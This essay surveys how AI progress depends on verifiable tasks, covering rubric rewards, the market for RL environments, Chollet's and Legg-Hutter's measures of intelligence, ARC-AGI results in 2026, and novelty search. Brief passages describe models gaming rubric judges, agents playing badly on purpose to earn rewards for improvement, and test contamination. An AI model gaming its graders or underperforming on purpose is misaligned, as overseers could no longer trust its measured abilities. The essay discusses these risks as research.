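All four complaints leave open why progress should follow specification so closely. Part of the answer lies in how reinforcement learning on language models works. The model attempts the same task many times, a verifier scores each attempt, and the training algorithm strengthens whatever the better attempts did. If every attempt gets the same score, a typical algorithm learns nothing from that task. For a model that succeeds with probability $p$ on each try, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent tries is

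$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a model succeeds 2% of the time, it has about a 73% chance of solving the task at least once in 64 tries. If it succeeds once in 10,000 tries, that chance falls to about 0.6%, and nearly all the computing is wasted. This fits what Barber and Denain heard from people who build and buy such tasks. Several wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, and one suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

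The process needs enormous numbers of scored attempts, so scoring each one has to take little time and computation. In 2025, Jason Wei, a colleague of Yao's, turned this into a rule in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five conditions that make a task verifiable. Two of his examples, a sudoku and the proposal to eat only bison and broccoli, differ greatly in how well they meet those conditions.

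| Condition | A completed sudoku | A diet of bison and broccoli |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People agree on what a good solution is | Yes, the rules settle it | Partly; they may value weight, fitness and long life differently |
| A check takes seconds | Yes | No, it takes years |
| Many solutions can go through the check at once | Yes | Only with a separate group of volunteers for each diet |
| The result closely tracks quality | Yes | No; volunteers stray, and much else affects health |
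| Solutions can be ranked by degree | Not with a plain right-or-wrong check | Yes, in principle |

The diet does better on the last condition, but that is the easiest one to fix when a task doesn't meet it. Wei points out that averaging right-or-wrong results over many examples gives a continuous measure.

A laboratory can use a verifier that meets these conditions during training to decide which attempts to reinforce, and afterwards to show that the new model is better. As a result, performance improves first on checkable tasks, and everyone can see the improvement. A task with no good verifier is hard to train on and hard to score, so slow progress on it may not show up in any published number. Wei therefore expects a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much stronger on whatever is easy to check.

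Wei's evidence for the law is weaker than it looks. He observes that most proposed benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But he also says that a benchmark which failed the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. The record therefore contains few hard-to-verify tasks, so it cannot show how much worse AI does on them. A good verifier is also not enough on its own. A proof checker can quickly judge any formal proof, but it gives no useful signal about a theorem that the model never manages to prove. The law covers this case only because Wei limits it to tasks that are "possible to solve".

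Verifiability also depends partly on human work. Preparing an answer key for a mathematics contest, or a thorough set of tests for a programming exercise, makes every later check fast. Wei calls this front-loading, and it is close to what the critics mean by defining a problem, because the work comes before the competition starts and gets little of the credit.

Sometimes the narrowness does not matter. Google's AlphaEvolve repeatedly guesses and checks solutions to problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of unit size. In ordinary machine learning, a program that worked only on its training problem would be a failure, but here, as Wei notes, that problem is the one people want solved.

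### Rewards without a programmable goal

Many useful tasks have no answer key, but researchers have tried for years to train agents on them. An early attempt was BASALT, a competition first held in 2021 in the video game Minecraft. Its tasks included making a waterfall and building a house that suited its village. The organisers described each task in plain English and gave no reward function, and human judges compared videos of the agents at work. Human comparison works for a competition with a few dozen entries, but it is far too slow for training that needs a judgment on each of millions of attempts.

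Laboratories now often use a rubric, a written list of criteria that a language model applies to each attempt. For instance, a task might ask for slides based on a short brief. The rubric could give three points for correct figures, two for a clear recommendation and one for staying under ten slides. If $w_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 when the slides meet it and 0 when they do not, the reward is

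$$r=\frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Slides that lack only the recommendation would earn 4/6, or about 0.67. A rubric meets three of Wei's conditions because it is quick, handles many attempts at once and gives partial credit. It is weaker on agreement and noise, because experts may disagree about the criteria and a model can learn to produce a sentence that the judge accepts as a clear recommendation even though it recommends nothing sensible.

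The people Barber and Denain spoke to consistently said that resistance to this kind of cheating was the most important quality of an environment. When good examples are easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to build, some laboratories train the model to imitate the examples instead of using a reward.

Brian Zhan, a venture investor, was harsher in his 2026 machine learning conference talk, *The RL Environment Land Grab*. Its abstract calls environments built on human feedback "gameable by construction", on the grounds that people give opinions, not measurements. Zhan prefers rewards from the physical world, such as laboratory experiments on new materials. These are harder to game but slower to obtain, and Wei considers speed critical. Wei credits fast iteration for digital progress's lead over physical progress.

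Rubrics let laboratories train on a wider range of tasks, but somebody still has to write down what counts as a good result, such as what a good set of slides contains, before the model starts.

### How neglected is it?

The word "neglected" fits academic research fairly well. Yao points out that ImageNet, arguably the most influential benchmark, has less than a third of AlexNet's citations. The paper that introduced the transformer has over 160,000 citations, while the report on its main translation benchmark has about 1,300. Raji and colleagues describe how users of a public dataset repository founded in 1987 came to concentrate on a few datasets, including one on irises and one on wine. The computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff complained that a great many researchers had tried to build the best iris or mushroom classifier, with no apparent effect on botany or mycology. In a 2021 study of dataset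 use across machine learning, Bernard Koch and colleagues found that researchers working on particular tasks were concentrating on fewer and fewer datasets.

The transformer collects citations from every field that uses it, so the comparison partly reflects how widely useful a good method is, as Yao himself says. Results can also be compared only if many groups use the same benchmark, so some concentration is necessary. Still, the figures support the claim that it was easier to build a career in machine learning on methods than on tasks.

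In industry, by contrast, training on automatically checkable rewards became a major new stage of model development in 2025, according to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (quoted in Willison 2025). A market for environments grew up to supply it, and estimates of its size vary enormously. Barber and Denain cite a news report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. In *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, Wing VC estimates that Anthropic spends tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments, and expects that spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Both figures may be right, because the lower one covers existing contracts with outside suppliers in two areas, while the higher one was a plan under discussion. Zhan's abstract describes the leading laboratories as "budgeting billions".

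Some of these sources have a financial interest in the trade. Wing VC has invested in Bespoke Labs, which builds environments to train and test agents. Bespoke Labs raised $40 million in July, according to Dina (2026), in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*. In October, the startup Plato raised $16 million to build simulated jobs for agents, with Microsoft's AI chief Mustafa Suleyman among the backers, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*.

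Computing power still costs far more than environments. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, so even a billion-dollar budget for environments would be about a twentieth of that. The gap per task is much smaller. They report an estimate that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task, so for a task at the top of the usual price range, a laboratory pays nearly as much to define the task as to train on it.

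Most of this money seems to be spent on familiar kinds of tasks. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost about $300,000. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs focus on what is valuable and quantifiable, and that office work is perfect for that. A researcher at one lab complained about the many useless environments built on buggy copies of websites. Several people said the hard part was managing the contractors who write the tasks and checking their work.

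So companies no longer neglect making problems, but Yao wanted people to question the assumptions that tests share, and companies can build a thousand more spreadsheet tasks without doing that. Some of this questioning seems to have started, since Barber and Denain report growing demand for longer tasks and for tasks that involve a conversation with the user. But much of the work is secret. A laboratory that wants exclusive use of an environment pays four to five times the usual price, and outsiders then can't compare methods on it. Donoho thought open comparison was the main strength of the common task framework.

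### More environments or better learning

In the interview with Sutskever, Patel described two ways to respond to a model that wins coding competitions but shows poor judgment about a real codebase. Developers could widen the set of training environments to cover judgment, rewarding models for building good applications as well as for winning contests. Or they could ask why so much success at competitive programming hasn't already improved the model's judgment, and look for a way of learning that transfers between environments.

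Patel favours the second. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, an essay he published a week later, he treats the trade in environments as evidence that something is missing. Companies were paying suppliers to teach models to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel, whereas people do not have to practise using every piece of software they might need. Patel argues that rehearsing skills in advance is pointless if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, and that human-level AI is not close if they will not.

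Patel illustrates this with a dinner conversation. A biologist said that part of her work was looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks this missed the point, because it isn't worth building a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for its next small task. Human workers are valuable to employers because they pick up such things from a few words of feedback.

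One counterargument is that laboratories need rehearsed skills only to build an automated AI researcher, and that copies of this researcher will then work out how to learn efficiently. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have failed to solve for decades. He adds that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make consultants' slides, so the laboratories must expect their models to go on learning poorly. This second reply is weak, since a company may teach its model to make slides because customers will pay for them this year, whatever it expects of later models.

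Another counterargument is that even if a model could learn Excel on the job, it would be more efficient to learn it once in training than again for every customer. Patel concedes this for common tools such as browsers, but he thinks people underrate how much of most jobs depends on company-specific knowledge, which no supplier can package in advance.

His dilemma is also less sharp than it looks. Later in the essay he predicts that learning on the job will arrive gradually, with first versions in 2026 and human-level ability perhaps five to ten years after that. Until then, rehearsal would be useful but not sufficient. Pilots and surgeons also rehearse, training for years before anyone relies on them, although they need far fewer examples than a model does.

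The argument from cost is harder to rebut. Patel estimates that a worker does about a hundred things a day that need judgment or knowledge picked up on the job, and that these change from day to day. At $200 to $2,000 per task, a billion dollars buys between 500,000 and 5 million tasks, even if the environments are free. By Patel's estimate, the workers at a company with 20,000 employees would do 2 million such things a day. Buying tasks could therefore never cover ordinary work one item at a time. It makes sense as a route to general ability only if practice on each task also improves performance on many others that nobody paid for.

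## The case for testing how quickly a system learns new tasks

If a system can't be trained on every task in advance, much depends on how quickly it learns new ones. Most benchmarks measure only how well a system performs, not how much data or built-in knowledge it needed to reach that level. In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed that tests should measure the learning itself. He also started a series of puzzle tests called ARC. In 2026 the best AI systems' scores on the newest version rose from almost zero to 100%.

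### How developers can buy skill

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that developers can raise a system's skill at a single task as far as they like without making it any better at learning. They can build in knowledge of the task or add training data. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov at chess, owed its skill to what its engineers built into it. To illustrate the use of training data, Chollet imagines a program that stores situations together with the right response to each, and handles a new situation by copying the response to the most similar stored one. This program hardly generalises, but it could master any video game if it stored enough situations, and the game can generate as many as needed.

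For example, OpenAI's Dota 2 system trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. However, it could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

Chess skill is good evidence of general ability in a person, because nobody is born knowing chess. A strong player must have learned it using abilities that are also useful for other tasks. In 1973 the psychologist Allen Newell listed planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning among the abilities that chess involves, and researchers assumed that a chess program would need them too. Deep Blue played chess without most of them, and researchers learned little about human thought from it.

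### Chollet's formula

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its starting knowledge and its experience into skill at new tasks. For a system that has to reach a set level of skill, the formula is

$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T \in \text{scope}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \cdot \frac{GD}{P + E}\right].$$

- $T$ is a task. The average runs over a chosen range of tasks, which Chollet calls the scope.
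- $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and $\omega_T$ is the value that people place on solving it.
- $C$ is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training with its situations, responses and feedback. The sum includes only the curricula from which the system reaches the required skill, and $p_C$ is the probability of each. A system that learns the task only half the time therefore gets roughly half the credit.
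- $GD$ is the generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that remains to be worked out by someone who has both the system's starting knowledge and the simplest program that copes with all the training situations.
- $P$, for priors, is the share of the solution that the system contains before training.
- $E$, for experience, is the relevant new information that the system receives during training, again relative to the size of the solution.

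Chollet measures information by the length of computer programs. Suppose the shortest program that solves a task is 1,000 bits long. If the shortest program needs only 900 bits when it can use the contents of the untrained system, the system's priors have a value of 0.1.

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty, the least familiar of these terms, with points on a line that a program must label true or false. The training points are −0.75, which is false, and 0.15, which is true. A very short program, "true if above zero", labels both correctly but fails on a new point, −0.1, whose correct label is true. A longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one succeeds. The task has some generalisation difficulty because the simplest summary of past experience is not enough for the new case.

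Suppose two systems reach the same skill at the same task. Let $\theta_T$ and $\omega_T$ both be 1, let both systems always succeed, and let $GD$ be 0.5 and $P$ be 0.1 for both. One system absorbs all the information it needs in the first ten steps of training, so its $E$ is 0.4. The other has to see the same information repeatedly over 100 steps. The formula counts the information each time the system sees it without having absorbed it, so its $E$ is 0.9. The fast learner scores $0.5/(0.1+0.4) = 1$ and the slow one scores $0.5/(0.1+0.9) = 0.5$, although an ordinary benchmark would give them the same score.

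A third system might contain the complete solution before training starts. It would also tie on the benchmark, but its $GD$ would be close to zero because it has nothing left to work out, so its score would be close to zero too. Built-in knowledge lowers a system's score both by raising $P$ and by lowering $GD$.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. Chollet offers the formula as a guide to designing tests and says other definitions may be equally valid. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six definitions, including Chollet's, and prefers one that combines predicting the future with benefiting from the predictions. But Chollet's definition is the most useful for the question of narrowness, because a low score is close to what "narrow in learning" means.

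### Universal intelligence

Chollet's formula needs somebody to choose the scope and the value of each task. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had tried to avoid such choices in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They had condensed some 70 definitions of intelligence into one, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and they took the widest range they could, namely every environment that a computer could simulate. For an agent $\pi$, their measure is

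$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi,$$

where $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, which is never more than 1. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. A 3-bit environment has a weight of $2^{-3} = 1/8$ and a 10-bit environment has a weight of $2^{-10} = 1/1024$, so the simpler one counts 128 times as much. An agent would gain more from collecting 1% of the reward in the 3-bit environment than from a perfect result in the 10-bit one.

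The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Intelligence tests rely on it too. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, though the formula $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter wanted an agent to do better on average if it prefers the simpler rule.

Deep Blue would score very low on this measure, because chess is only one environment, and a fairly complex one. Legg and Hutter compare it with an agent that records how much reward followed each action in each situation, then picks the best-looking action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. This agent would play chess very badly, but it would score higher than Deep Blue because it could exploit simple regularities in almost any environment.

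Legg and Hutter score an agent on its breadth, whereas Chollet scores it on how efficiently it acquires that breadth. In Legg and Hutter's sum, a slow learner loses only the reward it misses while learning, and an agent loses nothing for relying on built-in knowledge. An agent programmed with the right behaviour for thousands of simple environments could therefore score very well without learning anything, but it would score almost nothing under Chollet's formula.

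Chollet also rejects a single absolute scale of intelligence, which he compares with physical fitness. People who do well at one sport tend to do well at others, much as scores on different mental tests are correlated, but no athlete is fit for the surface of Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are nearly optimal at finding the shortest route through a small number of dots, but worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest. Chollet therefore wants to measure AI on the range of tasks that people can do. Legg and Hutter considered this bias towards humans a flaw in existing tests. They suspected that a person might not score especially high on the measure they proposed, because so much of the human brain is devoted to processing the senses.

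Universal intelligence cannot be computed, partly because the number of environments is infinite. In addition, to find $K$ for even one environment, someone would have to check every shorter program to see whether it describes the same environment. Some of these programs never finish, and no general method can tell which ones (the "halting problem"). A short description therefore gives only an upper limit on $K$, because in general nobody can prove that no shorter one exists.

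A program's length also depends on the programming language, or strictly on the reference machine that runs it. Legg and Hutter reply that switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for reasonable machines. But seven extra bits would reduce the weight of the 3-bit environment to that of the 10-bit one. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice of machine "highly nontrivial".

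Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, add that the measure ignores computing time. Two agents that would make the same moves get the same score, even if one would need infinite time to choose them. As a practical substitute, they propose that a computer generate random games, favouring simple ones, and give the agent a fixed amount of time for each. The agent may practise first, and it chooses when to start the scored part. They warn against simply rewarding improvement, because an agent could play badly on purpose at the beginning.

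### The case against generality

Chollet disagrees with Legg and Hutter about how to measure broad ability, but all three consider it worth pursuing. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, one of the creators of MNIST, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that generality is the wrong aim.

They first question the common idea that human intelligence is general and that AI should match it. They argue that people are good at what mattered for their survival, and think their intelligence is general because they cannot see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, and it is not particularly hard to write a program that plays far better. Many animals also do things that people cannot do well, such as navigating by echoes.

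Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. On their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time, memory and data, and within those limits can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with finite energy has less for each task the more tasks it takes on, and that each task's share shrinks to nothing if the number of tasks is infinite. Natural selection and markets tend to favour specialists for similar reasons, and the researchers expect the same of AI because customers will neglect a model that is too expensive or too inaccurate for the job they need.

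They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no learning method beats any other on average across all possible problems. To see why, suppose a program must answer yes or no for three points it has never seen. There are eight possible sets of correct answers. The table compares a predictor that always answers "yes" with one that answers "yes, no, yes".

| Correct answers | "Yes, yes, yes" gets right | "Yes, no, yes" gets right |
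| --- | --- | --- |
| yes, yes, yes | 3 | 2 |
| yes, yes, no | 2 | 1 |
| yes, no, yes | 2 | 3 |
| yes, no, no | 1 | 2 |
| no, yes, yes | 2 | 1 |
| no, yes, no | 1 | 0 |
| no, no, yes | 1 | 2 |
| no, no, no | 0 | 1 |
| **Average** | **1.5** | **1.5** |

Any other predictor would also average 1.5. For each point, the correct answer is "yes" in four of the eight rows and "no" in the other four, so either answer is right half the time. Earlier training data make no difference, because all eight rows remain equally likely whatever the data were.

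The weak point is the assumption that all eight are equally likely. Chollet notes that the tasks that matter in our universe are not drawn uniformly from all possible problems. Suppose the three points closely resemble earlier ones whose answer was "yes", so the top row has a probability of 65% and each of the others 5%. Then guessing "yes, yes, yes" gets 2.4 right on average, "yes, no, yes" gets 1.8, and "no, no, no" gets 0.6. The theorem shows that a learner needs assumptions about the world, but not that they must be specific to one narrow job. Assumptions such as "similar things behave alike" help with a vast number of tasks.

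The argument from finite energy has a similar gap. It assumes that every task needs its own share of resources and that learning one never helps with another. It also applies poorly to universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter's weights add up to a finite total, so a finite set of environments accounts for nearly all of it, and an agent could neglect the rest and lose little of its score. That set might still be far too large for any real machine to handle.

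These replies do not refute the more modest claim that a specialist will often beat a generalist with the same budget. For someone who only wants to win at chess, a chess program is the better choice. But Goldfeder and colleagues want a system that can learn to exceed people at any important task, and they would measure it by how fast it adapts to new ones. They accept a system that can do only a narrow range of tasks, as long as it can learn tasks its makers did not prepare it for. They largely agree with Chollet on what to test, even though they call his description of human intelligence as general "in a limited sense" a contradiction.

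### Three versions of ARC

Chollet published the first ARC test, now called ARC-AGI-1 (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), with his 2019 paper. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average, in which a rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one task, the rule is to complete a symmetrical pattern. The solver then gets a new grid and has to construct its partner, including its height and width, with three attempts to get every cell right.

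The design follows from Chollet's formula. Each task has its own rule and only a handful of examples, to limit experience. To keep priors equal, the tasks require only basic ideas about objects, goals, small numbers and shapes, and use no words or cultural symbols. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) notes that children typically acquire this knowledge before the age of four. Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 tasks secret so developers could not prepare for them.

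The test remained hard for AI systems for about five years. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet later set up with Mike Knoop to run the tests, describes this history in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In a 2020 contest with 913 teams, the winner solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Larger language models brought little improvement for years. In 2024 the best contest score rose to 53.5%, thanks to systems that kept training on each task's examples during the test. Then OpenAI's models that reason before they answer did so well that ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) called for people to update all their intuitions about what AI could do.

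ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but combined several rules in one task, so people needed about 300 seconds per task instead of 30. The best contest entry that year reached 24%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the next year's winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25% and that four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. Commercial models had reached that level earlier. When the third version came out in March 2026, The Decoder described the first two as effectively saturated, meaning that the best systems scored too high for the tests to separate them.

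ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with short games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to experiment to learn what the keys do and how to win. Each game combines several mechanics that build on one another from level to level.

The foundation set up a small game studio to make these games and tried to make each one novel. It considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Apart from the easy opening levels, each level had to be hard enough that random play would solve it no more than once in 10,000 tries. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level.

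Speed of learning enters the score directly. If a good human player needs $h$ actions for a level and the AI needs $a$, the AI's score for that level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a limited bonus for beating the human. An AI that takes 20 actions where the human took 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. All the actions that an AI spends on finding out how the game works count against it, unlike the free practice that Schaul and colleagues would allow. Thinking does not count as an action, however long it takes.

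When the foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that each game was solved by some people. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, so an AI can be well ahead of most people before it reaches 100%.

### From under 1% to 100%

The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 hidden. Half of the hidden games are for testing commercial models over the internet, and half are for the contest. The hidden games are harder than the public ones, and the foundation deliberately gave them different mechanics.

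When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, Claude Opus 4.6 led the official ranking with 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% and 0.18% for those two models. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the record to 7.78% in July, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* then reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% (TecStudio, *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas*, 2026). On the standard harness that month, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, an ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to his post *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*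 (2026).

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness adapted to the developer's models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |

These scores could mean that models have learned to learn new tasks, or that developers, deliberately or not, trained them for this kind of test. The second case would be an example of the problem Chollet warned about, in which training raises a system's skill without improving its general ability to learn, except that here the skill would be handling novel tasks.

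### What the harness changes

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why the harness affects scores so much. After each move, the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again every turn. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI changed the harness to keep the reasoning and to summarise old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

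The adapted harness that ARC Prize now uses alongside the standard one does much the same. It contains no hints about the games, so a developer who supplies it is not building in skill at ARC-AGI-3. It also makes the comparison with people fairer, because human testers could remember what they were thinking a minute earlier. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it is the same for all companies' models, and because ARC Prize thinks a true AGI should manage with only the notes it chooses to write.

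GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that the standard harness mainly tests this note-taking. The model scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every reasoning-effort setting with the adapted harness, but between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard one.

Other harnesses do improve a model's performance. Zeng and colleagues built one that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens and use it to plan moves. It reached about 99% on the public games with two Claude models. This result is an achievement, but some of the intelligence behind it belongs to the people who devised the strategy. The foundation had earlier tested a harness whose designers had seen only three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game but left it at 0% in another game.

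The improvement from July to September is too large for the harness alone to explain. On the standard harness, the record rose from 7.78% to 62.7%. If memory had tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the hidden games, as it did on the public ones, the model would have reached about 22%, still far below GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%.

### Learning, or training for the test?

The best evidence that GPT-6 Astra was really learning is how few actions it needed. With the adapted harness, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even when it succeeded. A program trying memorised solutions from other games one by one would have wasted many actions. The model's notes also suggest that it was working out rules. It invented a compact notation for each game, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20),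 empty, facing west".

Hidden games keep a model from memorising the answers, but they do not stop a developer from training it on thousands of similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this can work for the older puzzles. A model invents new tasks of the same kind, solves them, checks the solutions automatically and trains on the reasoning that succeeded. After millions of rounds, a hidden task will usually resemble something the model has practised. Chollet had intended it to be hard to generate more data for ARC's tasks, but the winner of the 2025 contest relied on generated tasks.

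The foundation believes that something like this happened to the first two versions, whether or not the developers intended it. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the instructions mentioned neither ARC nor colours, and the grids contained only numbers. The model still wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, which matches ARC's colour code. OpenAI also told ARC Prize that the training data for an early version of o3 included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset.

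ARC-AGI-3 shows no comparable sign of contamination, and it is harder to train for because its hidden games differ from the public ones. But its format has been public since March, and laboratories already buy training environments in bulk. The foundation wants its official ranking to discount gains from preparing for the test, but it can test commercial models only through their developers' own services and cannot inspect their training data.

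The contest shows how far deliberate preparation can go. Its entries are built for the task and run offline with strict limits on computing. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, about what the best commercial models scored on the standard harness, though the hidden games were different. An ARC Prize report on an earlier stage describes a Tufa Labs entry that ran an open model with 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A system can therefore score high without being good at learning in general. But the team credited its progress to better general-purpose models and to giving them images, and found that hand-crafted tools made the results worse.

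The cost of a run does not show whether the model was working things out or drawing on practice. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% at a cost of $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. Human testers received about $13 for each game they tried and $5 more for each one they completed, so the model cost nearly 20 times as much. The difference matters for the foundation's definition of AGI, which requires a system to acquire skills as efficiently as people do. Chollet's formula leaves computing out, although he suggests adding it for some purposes. With its reasoning switched off, the model cost even more to run, $23,457, so most of the money probably went on reading long records of coloured grids.

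In terms of Chollet's formula, counting actions measures experience during the test, $E$, and shows that the best models need no more of it than people do. It does not measure $P$, which could be very large for a model that has trained on much of the internet and an unknown number of games. The two explanations are also compatible, because a model may have practised on so many unfamiliar games that it became good at learning new ones, much as a person might.

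AI agents can therefore now learn unfamiliar short games with fixed rules from little experience. It is uncertain how far this ability extends beyond such games. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended, but that data could have included a great deal about the original Slay the Spire. ARC Prize notes that its games are predictable and closed-ended, unlike the real world. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates" the test. Knoop responded that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

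A benchmark's most informative scores come from the day a new version is released, before anyone can train for it. In March 2026, models that had come close to the maximum score on ARC-AGI-2 scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. This suggests that much of their success on the older puzzles came from practice with that format. But in July, OpenAI found that the test harness was deleting the models' reasoning after every move. If it was already doing so in March, some of the failure was due to the test rather than the models.

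## The case that systems must generate their own problems

People designed every ARC game, and they had to design a new kind of test each time AI systems mastered the last one. Kenneth Stanley, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Rui Wang, who worked together at Uber's AI laboratory, doubt that any list of tasks written in advance can lead to general intelligence. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) argue that the series of tasks leading from current AI to the most advanced AI is too long and unpredictable for anyone to foresee, so a system will have to invent tasks as well as solve them. Evolution, the only process that had produced human-level intelligence, did both. For example, it produced tall trees with leaves that were hard to reach, and then giraffes that could reach them.

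Clune calls a system that would develop general intelligence on its own an "AI-generating algorithm". It would search for network designs, learning rules and training environments at the same time. Stanley complains in *Open-endedness* that almost nobody has heard of the underlying problem, which is how to make a process that produces new things indefinitely.

### How a goal can mislead a search

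The argument grew out of the simpler observation that rewarding progress towards a goal can stop a search from reaching it. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get free, you first have to push your fingers further in, which looks like a step backwards. A search that keeps only what brings it closer to the goal will never take that step. Lehman and Stanley call such goals deceptive. They point out that the intermediate results that lead to a solution, which they call "stepping stones", may look nothing like it.

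They tested the idea on simulated robots in mazes. A small neural network steered each robot, using sensors that detected nearby walls and the direction of the exit. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly kept the networks with the best scores and made altered copies of them. In one version, a robot scored higher the closer it was to the exit when time ran out. The mazes had dead ends near the exit, so a robot could score well by getting stuck in one.

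In the other version, called novelty search, the exit had no effect on the score. A robot scored well if it stopped far from where other robots had stopped. For a robot that ends at position $x$, the score is

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(x,\mu_i),$$

where $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ are the $k$ nearest end positions of other robots in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones. With $k=3$, a robot that stops 1, 2 and 3 units from its nearest neighbours scores 2, and one that stops 10, 12 and 14 units away scores 12. (The maze experiment squared the distances, which changes the numbers but not the idea.) Once many robots have ended up in a dead end, stopping there earns almost nothing, so the search moves on.

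| Result | Novelty search | Search for the exit | Random selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium maze, runs that found a solution | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Medium maze, average number of trials needed | 18,274 | 56,334 | |
| Hard maze, runs that found a solution | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
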